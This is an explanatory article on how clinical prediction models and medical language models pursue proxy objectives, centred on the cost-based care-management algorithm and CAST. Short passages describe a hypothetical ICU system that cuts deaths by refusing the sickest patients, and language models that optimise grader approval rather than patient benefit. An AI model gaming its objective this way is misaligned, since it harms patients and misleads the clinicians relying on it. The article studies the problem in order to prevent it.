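# Designing clinical decision-support AI to limit harm from proxy objectives

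## How a medical AI comes to pursue the wrong goal

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians predictions, alerts, options or recommendations about a particular patient. It predates the current excitement about artificial intelligence. Hofmann (2024) points out in *Artificial intelligence* that electrocardiogram machines have supported doctors' decisions without attracting much attention.

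Clinical decision support includes many kinds of software. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which kinds fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. CITI Program, a training provider, highlights examples including order sets that follow a clinical guideline, drug-interaction warnings, and ranked lists of possible treatments or diagnoses. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm AGG, adds a score for future cardiovascular risk calculated from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results.

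People usually write the rules for drug-interaction warnings by hand, without training a model, but a risk score comes from a prediction model. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* divides these models into diagnostic ones, which estimate the probability that a person has a condition now, and prognostic ones, which estimate the chance of some event over a set period. Developers gather the records of past patients and separate the inputs (age, blood pressure, test results) from the label, which is the recorded value the model is to predict. A loss function measures the model's errors, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

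Language models that answer doctors' questions are trained in more stages. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes all of them as loss minimisation. The model first learns to predict a large body of text, then to reproduce reference answers. In reinforcement learning it produces its own answers, and training pushes up the reward, the score those answers earn. For a medical assistant, the score may come from a grader who marks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points.

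Training needs a number for every case, but what clinicians and patients want seldom comes as a number. The intended outcome is what the builders hope to predict or improve, such as illness, recovery or benefit from a treatment. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in its place. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) give the examples of cost as a proxy for need and documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease. They stress that labels reflect the testing, coding and paperwork that produced them. Proxy misalignment occurs when doing well on the proxy can mean doing badly on the intended outcome.

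The usual measures of model quality do not detect a wrong goal. The most common is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1; an early sepsis model from the records company Epic scored 0.63 in an outside test. Another measure, calibration, is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Both are calculated against the recorded label, whether or not it matches the patient's actual condition. Humpherys and Jones (2026) warn in *Accuracy Is Not Risk* that a calibrated classifier is not automatically a valid model of what will happen to the patient.

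### Why more data does not close the gap

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the intended outcome, which the data do not contain, and Y for the proxy that they do. Let X stand for the model's inputs. If the loss is squared error, or the logarithmic loss that developers often use for yes-or-no labels, the predictor with the smallest possible average loss is E[Y|X], the average label among patients who share the same X. Training moves the model towards that. The clinician needs E[Y*|X]. For a model f and a patient with inputs x, the error that matters splits in two:

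f(x) − E[Y*|X=x] = (f(x) − E[Y|X=x]) + (E[Y|X=x] − E[Y*|X=x])

More records and better algorithms shrink the first bracket. The second does not contain f, so no improvement to f can change it.

In a hypothetical example, 20 in 100 patients in group A have a disease, and clinicians test 90% of the group. In group B, 30 in 100 have it, and clinicians test 40%. The test is perfect, sick and healthy people within each group are equally likely to get it, and the database codes every untested person as healthy. The labels therefore show 18 cases per 100 in group A and 12 in group B. A model that learns these labels without error will estimate the risks at 18% and 12%. These estimates are perfectly calibrated to the labels, but they rank the sicker group as lower risk. More records from the same hospitals would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

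The harm depends on how evenly the missing tests are spread across the two groups. If clinicians had tested 60% of each group, the model would estimate 12% for A and 18% for B. Both figures are too low, which matters if a doctor treats everyone above 15%, but B is still correctly ranked above A. The error could therefore be acceptable in a program that only ranks patients for a limited number of places.

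Testing the model on held-out patients does not reveal the problem, because their records carry the same kind of proxy label. Guerdan and colleagues separate two steps that developers often treat as one. In the measurement step, developers decide how recorded data will represent the target outcome, Y*. In the prediction step, they fit a model to the result. Accuracy on held-out labels tests only the prediction step, not the often unstated assumptions behind the measurement step. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, concludes that an algorithm may pass standard evaluations because it predicts the proxy accurately, yet be invalid for its target.

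Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work by Chouldechova and others. One imagines a model that predicts the proxy with perfect accuracy, then asks what worries remain. For groups A and B, the worry is that a model that predicted the label perfectly would call every untested patient healthy.

Y* is unobservable when it stands for something like "medical need", which no single test records, but other outcomes can be measured. A hospital that tested a random sample of group B would find the missing cases, though testing would cost money and someone would first have to suspect that the label was unreliable.

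### Where medical proxies come from

The gap has different causes, and it helps to sort proxies by where they originate.

Health care spending is a convenient proxy for illness because bills leave records. An algorithm that predicted future cost instead of illness gave Black patients lower need scores than their illness warranted, because the health system had historically spent less on them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can scale up racial bias, and that bias arising this way is harder to detect than bias from other sources.

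Recorded diagnoses look more medical, but a patient has one only if somebody makes it. Adebamowo and colleagues, drawing on work by Chang and others, describe negative labels that record the absence of a test, and the untested patients of group B are a simple version of this problem. Even when patients are tested, the diagnosis depends on a person. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that clinicians' judgement and the resources available can shape diagnostic labels and produce differences between populations that do not reflect differences in disease.

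Sometimes the label a model learns to predict is what clinicians did. *Machine learning prediction of physician-assigned treatment categories* describes a model trained on an Iranian registry of cardiac patients to predict the physician's treatment plan. One stated limitation is that the model may reproduce local habits and biases instead of finding the best treatment. Clinicians' behaviour also affects labels that seem to record facts about the body. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, cite endpoints whose timing is based on the first antibiotic, so the recorded event is partly a doctor's decision.

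A more misleading group of proxies consists of real outcomes that treatment has already altered. Even an outcome as objective as death can be the wrong label. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project to predict death from pneumonia so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Here Y is death under the care people received, while the admitting doctor needs Y*, death if the patient goes home. The team could have corrected the asthma rule, but it gave up its neural networks, its most accurate models, because nobody could see what other patterns of the same sort they contained.

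Using a model can also make its predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. They then die sooner, as predicted, and the model still distinguishes long survivors from short ones at least as well as before. The medical assumptions behind the example are realistic.

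For language models, the typical proxy is a grader's approval. The grader reads an answer but usually never learns what happened to a patient whose doctor followed it. If graders reward thorough, confident answers, training will make the model write that way, whether or not it recommends the right drug.

The last source of a wrong goal is the seller's commercial interest. Suppose a company tunes the order in which its software lists treatments to increase prescriptions of a sponsor's drug. The proxy Y is then sales, while the intended goal Y* is still the patient's benefit. Most proxies persist because they are convenient, but this one also makes the seller money, so the seller has little reason to look for the gap between Y and Y*.

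*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) considers clinical risk tools that predict cost or recorded diagnoses instead of need and also inform treatment. Treatment changes both the outcome and how it is recorded, so the proxy's error can differ between treated and untreated patients, and a correction estimated from one group may not work for the other.

### Goodhart's law and the CAST trial

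The gap between a proxy and the intended outcome can also grow beyond what was in the data. A proxy may track the outcome well while people only observe it, but stop doing so once they try to change the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

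Ueda, Walston and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare*, give a hypothetical case in which a system meant to lower deaths in intensive care could succeed by refusing to admit the sickest patients. The death rate gave some indication of the quality of care before it was optimised, but afterwards it depends more on which patients are admitted. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, whose examples come from driving and programming, add that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between the criterion and the intended goal, and that they can do this without deception, just by optimising an incomplete criterion. On this account, a better model may widen the gap.

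Medical researchers have already seen this problem cause harm with drugs. Clinical trials often rely on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival because they arrive sooner or cost less to collect. Hofmann remarks that surrogates do not always match the hard endpoints they represent. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the key example.

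Heart attack survivors often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who do have a higher risk of sudden death. Suppressing the beats therefore looked like a way to save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it was. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes a first phase in which 2,309 patients tried one or more of three drugs while a portable recorder monitored their hearts. A drug suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 patients (75%), and the investigators then randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo. The randomized trial therefore included only patients in whom a drug had already improved the proxy measure, irregular heartbeats.

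After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Patients on the drugs had two and a half times the risk of death, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), which also says that the mechanism behind the excess deaths remained unknown. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that a follow-up trial of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early, after excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and with little prospect of a long-term benefit.

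The proxy, irregular heartbeats, did predict sudden death, and a more precise recorder would only have confirmed that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. A randomised comparison exposed the harm because it counted deaths, and so measured Y*.

The parallel with software is limited because a drug acts directly on the heart and can kill in a way unrelated to the beats it suppresses, while a risk score harms patients only through what people or other machines do with it. Designers of decision support therefore have some extra opportunities to prevent harm.

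### Where a designer can act

Designers can first choose the objective, meaning the label, loss or reward the system trains on. They can then decide which data and sources it may use, and then which outputs it may give. They can also adjust the confidence it states, have it refer some cases to a clinician, and arrange for people to review its advice and monitor it after release. For each measure, they can check whether it adds information about Y* or only more about Y.

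Whether a measure provides information about Y* is often less obvious than its name suggests. Testing a random sample of group B does provide it. Recalibrating the model against the old records only matches its predictions to the label, so that 12% of patients given a 12% risk have the label. Referral helps if the clinician has information the record lacks, such as the patient's own account of the symptoms. It helps much less if the clinician reads the same record with the same habits that produced the label. A monitoring team that tracks AUROC would have passed the imaginary radiotherapy model, but comparing survival with and without the model could have caught the harm. A few measures are worth having even though they provide no information about Y*. For example, a rule that no score may be the sole reason to withhold treatment limits the harm from a wrong score without correcting it.

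## A worked case: the algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Researchers have tried several of these measures on a single dataset, the records behind the algorithm that predicted health spending instead of illness. Outsiders can rarely see inside a commercial product, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to this algorithm's inputs, label and scores, along with the patients' bills and medical records, for their 2019 *Science* paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

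### The programme and the score

A large American academic hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme. Such programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, so places are expensive and scarce. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score during the enrolment period. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who saw extracts from each patient's records and insurance claims and a prompt to consider the programme. The study followed 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White between 2013 and 2015.

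The hospital wanted to know whom the programme would help most. That is a hard causal question, so health systems generally assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is not in the data either, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The design therefore used need as a proxy for benefit, and cost as a proxy for need. Nearly all the evidence concerns the second proxy.

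Cost was an understandable choice because sick people cost more on average and the programme existed partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### How an accurate score understated illness

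Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. The difference was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the gap. The paper suggests several other causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. It cites a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor. The hospital's data cannot show how much each cause contributed, but the algorithm would make the same error whatever the cause. If two patients are equally ill and one will cost $1,801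 less, an accurate prediction of cost ranks the less expensive patient lower.

Average costs and scores alone would not have revealed this. Black patients in the sample cost 12% more than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), and their average score was slightly higher. But they had nearly 60% more active chronic illnesses, an average of 1.90 each against 1.20.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrolment began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At a given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated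 that a blood pressure difference of this size implies 7.6% higher mortality, and that the HbA1c difference implies 30% higher mortality.

Of the patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above this cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. This is a good measure of how large the gap was, but hospitals should not expect a real model to reach it, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict and never brought in a sicker White patient from below the cutoff.

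### Measures that left the label alone

The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this did not help. The inputs included the previous year's diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, which reflected the lower spending on Black patients. Adding race would probably have changed little as long as the label was cost, since the score's cost predictions were already about right for both groups.

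The second safeguard, checking calibration by race, would not have exposed the problem, because the developers had chosen cost as the label and Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

One possible repair is to convert the existing cost score into a predicted number of health conditions. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, did this with the study's public data, which are synthetic records that imitate the patterns in the real ones without exposing any patient. On average, the converted score was almost exactly right, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient-year compared with 1.36 in the records. But it predicted 0.78 too few for patients with hypertension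 and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the sample, and too many for the healthier groups. For the sickest 3%, it predicted 4.3 conditions, compared with 7.7 in the records.

The translated score also underestimated the number of conditions Black patients had by 0.65 more than it did for White patients. Part of this gap arose because 49% of Black patient-years, compared with 33% of White ones, fell in the hypertension group, where the score was too low for both races. But within that group, a racial gap of 0.61 conditions remained. Such a translation also doesn't improve selection for a programme if it keeps patients in the same order, because the same people stay above the 97th percentile.

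Doctors could in principle have brought sick patients into the programme when the score ranked them too low, since they had the records and often knew the person. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with simulated enrolment that took the same number of people from each score band. When they chose patients at random within each band, 18.3% were Black, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.83). When they chose the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band, 26.9% were Black.

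The result is just as poor if one ignores race and counts illness. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, about what random choice within the bands would have given (3.4%). Choosing the sickest patients in each band would have reached 6.4%. The data therefore held enough information to do much better, even with the cost score kept as the first filter. It would be unfair to blame only the doctors, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home, whether they had continuous insurance, and human factors that the researchers could not observe.

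Removing every input that did not describe current health worked better than removing race alone. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used the synthetic data to train two models to predict future cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model picked would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model identified more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

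The smaller model had less information, but past spending predicts future spending partly because it reflects how easily a person gets care. Without past spending, the model has to rely more on the illnesses themselves. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues removed past spending and the demographic inputs together, so the comparison does not show which mattered most. The actuarial firm Milliman also leaves prior cost out of its MARA risk models, to avoid raising the scores of people who use many services because of poor care rather than illness.

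### Changing the label

The most direct remedy is to change what the model predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the label, using two thirds of their sample and again excluding race, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

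| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group was 14.1% when the researchers trained their own model to predict total cost, and nearly doubled when they trained it to predict chronic conditions instead. (The share was 17.7% under the commercial model, which was trained on national data.) The chronic-conditions model was less accurate on spending, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, a drop of about a quarter.

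Whether that loss matters depends on what the programme is for. A hospital that wants to save money should care most about avoidable spending. The illness model's top group accounted for 18.2% of that spending, almost as much as the cost model's 18.7%. The model trained on avoidable cost did best, at 21.5%, and its top group also had a considerably higher share of Black patients than the cost model's. So total cost was a weak choice even for a hospital that cared only about its budget.

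Modenesi and colleagues compared cost and illness labels on the synthetic data and got a similar result. A model trained on illness had no detectable error in any of the patient groups they tested, and its overall gap between Black and White patients was only 0.13 conditions. Training on illness also removed a gap between the sexes. The model trained on cost had overestimated the number of conditions by 0.73 more for women than for men.

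After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the test counted illnesses. The size of the reduction is still encouraging, because a company may find it easier to accept a label that includes cost than to drop cost entirely.

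### How far the evidence goes

The detailed results come from insured patients at one hospital system. The manufacturer's replication makes it unlikely that the bias was limited to that system, but it did not repeat the comparison with doctors' choices. The two later papers used synthetic copies of the same hospital system's data.

A more serious gap is that nobody enrolled a patient using the new labels. The enrolment figures are simulations of who would get a place, and they don't show what would happen to those patients afterwards. If the programme does little for people with many chronic illnesses, or helps most those who are only starting to get sick, then selecting patients by a better measure of need will still pick the wrong ones. Changing the label fixes the use of cost as a proxy for need, but the algorithm still treats need as a proxy for benefit. Testing whether the patients it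 selects are the ones who benefit most would take a trial that randomly assigned places and measured patients' health.

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for illness, since it depends on diagnosis. If Black patients at this hospital had more undiagnosed illness than White patients because they received less care, the true gap was larger than 4.8 against 3.8. The laboratory results help somewhat, because a high blood sugar reading does not depend on a doctor's opinion, but they exist only for patients who were tested. The count also gives an underactive thyroid, which was more common among White patients, the same weight as kidney failure, which was more common among Black patients.

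One group of patients in the synthetic data illustrates the difficulty. They had relatively high earlier costs but no routine laboratory tests, and the translated cost score predicted 0.92 conditions where the records showed 0.20. Modenesi and colleagues count this as overestimation, and for many of these patients it probably was. Others may have had diabetes or kidney disease that no one had looked for, like the untested patients in group B.

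### What happened to cost-based scores

The paper did not name the manufacturer, but the press soon identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost". The company added that the score was only one of many pieces of information used to choose patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The enrolment figures are hard to reconcile with that defence, at least at this hospital, because the patients chosen looked much like a random draw within each score band.

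An Optum spokesperson later called the case one health system's "incorrect use" of a tool for estimating future costs, according to Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, a version of a story from the magazine *Undark*. Obermeyer agreed that the model was unbiased as a predictor of cost, but replied that "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk". Both points can be true, because cost is the outcome an insurer wants to predict when setting a budget, but only a proxy for illness when a hospital uses the same model to decide who needs a nurse.

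Officials reacted quickly. New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, Fox 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies, according to Wyden's office. Some companies in the industry also checked their own products, including Milliman, which tested its MARA models in 2020 with measures similar to those in the *Science* paper.

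Cost-based selection extended beyond Optum. In October 2020 an investigation by the news site STAT found the same problem in multiple algorithms used in hospitals across the country, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020). More than three years later, Obermeyer (2024) stated in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". Developers were also still selling predictions of cost under names such as "health risks" and "health needs". He asked public health programmes to refuse to pay for products described in this way, and to test each algorithm on independent data against the outcome it claims to predict. At the same hearing, Wyden (2024) noted in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care* that the federal health department did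 not yet oversee such systems.

The situation in 2025 and 2026 is much less clear. The *Science* paper described a plan to build better health measures into a future version of the product, but there is no good public evidence that Optum released one or that the hospital changed its enrolment rule. Obermeyer returned to Congress in December 2025 for a U.S. House hearing on health costs. In his opening statement, he urged the Food and Drug Administration to focus on whether an AI system predicts what it is supposed to predict. He mentioned his earlier work on racial bias but did not say whether hospitals were still using cost scores to choose patients. In November 2026, Modenesi and colleagues described the use of commercial algorithms for care management as current practice, but they still cited the 2019 estimate of 200 million people for its scale.

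## Choosing what a prediction model should predict

The cost score went wrong before anyone trained a model, when its developers chose spending as the label. A team can make that choice more carefully by working through five steps:

1. Name the decision that the prediction will inform, including the alternatives and the moment when someone has to choose.
2. Name the intended outcome.
3. List the labels that the records could supply, and how each one gets into the record.
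4. Test each label against evidence from a different source.
5. Record the gap that remains between the label and the intended outcome.

Clinicians know which options are realistic and what information they will have when they choose. Patients should have the larger say in the intended outcome, since someone with end-stage cancer may care more about side effects than about the six-month survival that a model predicts. Nurses and coders can explain what a missing entry usually means. To test how well the proxy matches the intended outcome, clinicians can reassess a sample of cases, and patients can report how they feel. The people who will use the prediction must then judge whether the remaining gap between the two matters for their decision, because a developer can't tell that from accuracy figures.

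### Starting from the dataset

Developers often start with the list of labels because they already have a dataset. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten designs, published between January 2023 and June 2024, for decision-support tools that read the free text of health records. For each design, they used the clinical goal in the introduction to work out an ideal label, including who should assign it, and compared this with the label the developers used. In three of the ten designs, the developers' label clearly did not match the ideal one.

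One team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's official priority criteria, but its labels were past triage decisions that did not always follow those criteria. Another wanted to find depression that cancer doctors overlook, but its records labelled the overlooked patients as not depressed. The third wanted to match people with low back pain to the best treatment, but its data showed only where clinicians had referred each person and included no follow-up on who got better.

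The three teams knew about the problem and discussed it in their papers. The triage team judged that relabelling the records would take too long. The depression team tried several other labels and found none good enough, and the back-pain team had no access to treatment results. All three teams carried on anyway, and Kernahan and colleagues traced how other goals came to justify this. The triage and depression teams had aimed to make decisions both better and faster, so they could still pursue speed. The back-pain team could still measure whether adding text from referral letters improved its predictions, a technical question it could study with any consistent label. And each team could publish something new whether or not its tool met the clinical goal.

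It is fine to publish an attempt that fell short, but none of the teams discussed whether a faster process was useful without better decisions. A triage tool that reproduces the old categories also reproduces, more quickly, the inconsistency the hospital wanted to remove. Kernahan and colleagues say that they cannot infer how common this is, and ten papers from one part of the field would not show it. They could also detect only mismatches that the papers disclosed, so the other seven labels may be unsound too.

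Interviews with data scientists suggest that the pattern is common. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, seven of them in healthcare, about how they had built labels in past projects. They wanted a label to be valid, but also simple, predictable from the inputs, portable to other settings and affordable to obtain. When a label failed one of these criteria, they often swapped it for another or combined several outcomes into one. Health spending does well on every criterion except validity, which helps explain why so many developers chose it.

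Guerdan and colleagues partly defend this improvisation. Textbook measurement assumes that researchers can define a concept and then collect data to fit it, but most of these teams had to use whatever data existed. That is a fair reason not to treat the five steps as a one-way sequence. However, a team that swaps labels because the first was hard to predict should return to the decision and check whether the new label still informs it.

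### Five ways a label can miss

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes measurement from prediction and lists five problems that can make a label differ from its target. The table illustrates them using the decision whether to test an emergency patient for a blocked coronary artery.

| Problem | What goes wrong | In the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The label differs systematically from the outcome it represents | A billing code records a heart attack that the patient did not have |
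| Intervention effects | Past treatment changed the outcome | Patients whose arteries doctors reopened do well, so they look low-risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after some decisions | Only tested patients have a test result |
| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on patients' characteristics | Doctors mostly tested people with chest pain, so the data contain few results for people with nausea alone |
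| Confounding | Something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome | The doctor ordered a test because the patient looked grey |

Measurement error can occur in any prediction task. The other four problems arise when a decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes that outcome, as most medical decisions do. Confounding is the hardest to correct because the usual statistical methods can adjust only for recorded information.

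Researchers have mostly designed experiments as if these problems did not exist. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictive models, and 66 of them treated the label as the real goal, assumed that the person and the model saw all the relevant information, and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes. Such experiments can show that a person and a model together predict a label better than either does alone, but they can't show whether the label is worth predicting, which a hospital needs to know.

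### Testing a label against other evidence

When the records contain several plausible labels, a team can train a model on one and see how well it predicts the rest. Guerdan and colleagues call this method "outcome cross-validation", and the comparison of cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness in the last section was an example. The method works badly if all the labels share a flaw. Diagnoses, prescriptions and bills all depend on a patient getting to a doctor, so a model trained on one can predict the others well even though they all miss patients who didn't get to one.

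A sensitivity analysis measures how wrong the label would have to be to change the conclusion. Take the two groups from the first section, with 18 recorded cases per 100 people in group A and 12 in group B. If clinicians tested 90% of group A, its true rate is 20 per 100. Group B is sicker if clinicians tested fewer than 60% of its members, since 12 divided by 0.6 is also 20. The hospital can therefore tell whether its ranking is wrong by finding out whether group B's testing rate is below 60%, even if it can't determine the exact rate.

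Coston proposes a test that can show that a finished algorithm is invalid. The test calibrates the algorithm's scores separately for each outcome, then compares how well they predict the intended target with how well they predict a sensitive attribute, such as race. If the error is not clearly smaller for the target, there is little reason to believe the algorithm measures it. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, and the test still requires a usable measure of the target.

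Emergency care offers a good example of evidence from outside the label. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on tested patients to predict whether a test would find a blockage, and it assigned high risk to many patients doctors had not tested. Those patients had no test results, so the doctors might have been right not to test them.

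Filling in untested patients' missing results with the model's own predictions would have been unreliable, because doctors had information that the model lacked. Some patients had electrocardiogram tracings on file, which the main model did not use. When the researchers added the tracings, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The main model had overestimated the risk of patients whom doctors had good reason not to test.

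The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the high-risk untested patients in the thirty days after their visit. These patients had serious cardiac events at rates well above the thresholds at which clinical guidelines recommend testing, and a third of those events led to death. The researchers also compared patients across shifts, because some shifts of staff test more readily than others and patients don't choose their shift. This comes close to testing a random sample of group B without running an experiment. Among high-risk patients, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts had a death rate over the following year that was 2.5 percentage points lower, a reduction of 32%. Across all patients, there was no significant difference.

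Where no such accident of scheduling exists, a team can ask clinicians to review old cases and assign the label themselves. Yang and colleagues set conditions for this in their work on predicting events that clinicians have yet to recognise. Reviewers should see only the records available at the time, with patients who later had the event mixed among those who did not, because reviewers who know the outcome may find warning signs that nobody could have recognised as such beforehand. The team should also report how well the reviewers agreed, keep a record of their original disagreements, and not automatically count unclear cases as negative.

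### Patients' pain as the label

For some outcomes, the patient's own report is the best measure. Doctors usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee from an X-ray, using a scale developed in the 1950s with a not very diverse group of patients. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) notes that people on low incomes report more pain than others with the same grade. Some had therefore suspected a cause outside the knee, such as stress.

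Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley trained a neural network on the same kind of X-ray to predict how much pain the patient reported in that knee, rather than the radiologist's grade. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the study used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people for training and 11,320 observations from 1,295 people for validation.

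The researchers then measured how much the difference in pain between Black patients and others shrank when they compared knees of equal severity. It shrank by 9% (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%) when radiologists graded severity and by 43% when the network scored it. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and for patients with less education. The network did worse when the researchers removed one of these groups from its training data, even when they kept the number of patients the same.

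Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, concluded that "the pain is in the knee". That is right for a good part of the pain, since the network's only input was the X-ray and it would have failed if the image held no trace of the pain. But more than half of the racial difference in pain remained unexplained. An X-ray can also reveal other things about a patient, such as body weight, so a pattern that predicts pain is not necessarily damage to the joint.

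Later work fits the idea that the old grade is a limited guide to pain. *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* (2023) compared X-ray grades with symptoms in 359 people in their seventies from Hertfordshire, England. Clinicians' grades were only moderately good at distinguishing people with pain or poor function from those without, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70. Among women, a network that graded X-rays on the same scale did about as well as the clinicians. Automating the grading saves labour but does not make the grade a better guide to symptoms.

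Ethicists cite the pain study as an example of machine learning built to remedy a disparity, as in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022). Stanford HAI suggests that more minority and low-income patients would qualify for knee replacements if doctors used the network's score. They might, but a surgeon choosing patients needs to know whose pain the operation will relieve. Pain before surgery is still only a proxy for that, though a better one than a grade on an X-ray scale from the 1950s.

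### When treatment has shaped the outcome

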